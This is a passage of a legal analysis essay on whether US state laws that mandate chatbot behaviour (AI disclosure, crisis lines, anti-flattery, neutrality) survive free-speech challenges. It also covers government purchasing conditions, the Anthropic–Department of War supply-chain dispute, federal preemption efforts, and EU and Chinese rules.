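No widely reported ruling has decided whether a companion chatbot law is constitutional. The nearest case in 2026 was xAI's suit against Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualized pictures of people from ordinary photographs. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt argued in detail that the ban was far too broad. But a federal judge refused to block it in September, finding that the state's interest in protecting people from such images weighed heavily in the state's favor (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). A state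 defending a ban on flattery would have a harder time showing comparable harm.

If courts decide that chatbot output isn't speech, safety rules will become much easier to defend. But so will rules about political content, because the decision would remove the main legal barrier to them.

### Four rules compared

The table assumes that the output does count as speech and that a state imposes each rule by law.

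| Rule | In its favor | Main legal weakness | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that you are an AI | A short, undisputed fact about the company's own product | Frequent repetition might be unduly burdensome | Best |
| Give the crisis line number | A fact, with a small burden and a serious purpose | It concerns somebody else's service | Good |
| Do not flatter minors | States have a strong interest in protecting children | It restricts speech by its content, and "flattery" is vague | Uncertain |
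| Be ideologically neutral | Little, outside government purchasing | Officials would have to judge political viewpoints | Poor |

The AI notice fits *Zauderer* almost exactly, since "You are talking to an AI" takes no side in a scientific dispute. A warning about harm is legally riskier, as social media cases show. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have required platforms to regularly send pop-ups to minors. The Center Square's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) quotes a lawyer for NetChoice, the industry group that sued, who said a state can't force companies to adopt its position on "important and controversial topics". Colorado appealed. NetChoice has also sued over Minnesota's mental health label for social media, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit* (2026) reports the group's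 argument that the state has other ways to warn residents. California's required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is open to the same objection.

Even a duty to disclose AI can fail in court when it applies to political speech. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). A state could much more easily defend rules for a homework tutor.

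Like the abortion notice in *NIFLA*, the crisis number requires an organization to tell people about a service it doesn't provide. But hardly anyone objects to the crisis line on political grounds, and preventing suicide is important enough that the rule might survive even strict scrutiny. A rule involving a more contested service, such as one requiring a tutor to refer pregnant students to an abortion clinic or to a center that opposes abortion, would risk being struck down.

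The flattery rule tells a company what its product may not say. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and declined to create a new exception for speech that might harm children. States would answer that they are regulating addictive design, and courts have split on similar arguments:

- In Arkansas, a judge blocked a law against social media features that companies know can cause harm. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports the finding that it covered too much protected speech.
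- The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are expressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.
- In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about its social media restrictions for minors, a decision that Masnick attributes to moral panic.

New York's version is especially vulnerable to legal challenge because it also restricts adults who haven't passed an age check. Connecticut's version is narrower and easier to describe as a rule about manipulation, since it covers only excessive praise meant to prolong a conversation.

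A neutrality law has the worst prospects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. Somebody would also have to decide which answers about taxes or immigration were neutral, and that decision might change after an election.

Requiring any of these rules to appear as a sentence in the system prompt would raise another issue, because users don't see the prompt. A state could say that the sentence is a machine setting, like a maximum temperature on a water heater, and communicates nothing. The company could reply that the prompt is where its employees write down what they want the product to express. Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* partly supports the company's argument. She suggested that an algorithm carrying out people's editorial choices has a stronger claim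 to protection than an AI that decides for itself what to remove. An instruction mandate might therefore interfere with the most clearly human part of the process.

### What the government can demand as a customer

A government has more freedom to dictate instructions for AI that it buys. The Defense Department's schools can ask for a history tutor that avoids partisan judgments, just as they can choose a textbook, and a company that dislikes the condition can decline the contract. This is why Executive Order 14319 could demand neutrality from federal vendors, even though a law imposing it on everyone would probably fail in court.

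The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program. The Supreme Court drew this boundary in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down the condition for the US groups that had sued. Under this rule, a school could specify how the AI tutor it buys discusses history, but not how the vendor's public chatbot does.

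In practice, a contract's conditions can change what other customers get. Crowell & Moring's legal guide *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the federal government is the world's largest buyer, so its terms can affect how companies develop products. System prompts reduce this problem because a vendor can write one for its federal customer and leave everyone else's unchanged. A condition on how the vendor trains its model is much harder to confine to the federal contract, since few companies can afford a separate model for each customer.

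Being a buyer also doesn't give the government a general right to punish contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work for criticizing officials, though courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Mandated instructions face a political objection that doesn't depend on court doctrine. An official with the power to add "give the crisis line number" to every prompt may also be able to add a political opinion, and a later official may be able to delete a safeguard. The best recent example of a government trying to remove safeguards is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, though it concerned contract terms, not a system prompt.

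*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the basic facts. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

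Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department argued that a private vendor shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that Anthropic could change how its models behaved, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

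On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March.

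Two courts have reached different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but found that barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated civilian work went far beyond that. The department had also continued to negotiate with Anthropic, and Michael wrote on March 4 that the two sides were "very close". She set aside the designation, which relied on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She didn't decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

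The government had made a second designation under a broader 2018 law. Only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under that law, and on September 25 it upheld this one by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports the majority's view that a company can be a risk under this law without any bad motive. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

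Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about speech partly because they disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the refusal itself. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned in March whether punishing a company for refusing to take part in something amounts to punishing speech. If it doesn't, the First Amendment offers little protection to a developer that keeps a safeguard without speaking publicly about it.

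The second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

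The dispute makes the political objection a serious one, since Anthropic lost much more than one contract for refusing to remove two restrictions. But the government used purchasing and security powers it already had, so avoiding prompt mandates would not have prevented this. The objection applies most strongly to laws that let officials write new instructions later. Officials have little room to abuse a statute that requires only a crisis number. New York's law is more open to abuse because it lets the attorney general add to the list of prohibited features.

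### Federal attempts to override state laws

State chatbot laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The order also called for a proposed federal statute that would replace many state AI laws but not those on child safety.

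An executive order can't override a state law by itself; only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation authorized by Congress can. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order on roughly these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

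Congress has the power but hasn't agreed on how to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Smith predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the November elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

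The June draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Most companion chatbot laws might have survived because they regulate the finished product. A rule about the homework company's prompt would probably also count as regulating a product, but a rule about how its supplier trains the model probably would not.

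### Europe and China

European companies also have a right to free expression, but courts there weigh it more readily against public health and consumer protection. In 2016 the EU's highest court upheld picture warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. A notice that a chatbot is an AI is a much smaller burden, so the EU AI Act's requirement to give one faces little legal risk.

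China's government openly dictates viewpoints. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tells companies to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of a sample of them. Companies can meet that standard with training, filters or a system prompt. A government can therefore impose its politics by regulating how a model behaves in tests, even if it doesn't dictate the text of the model's instructions.
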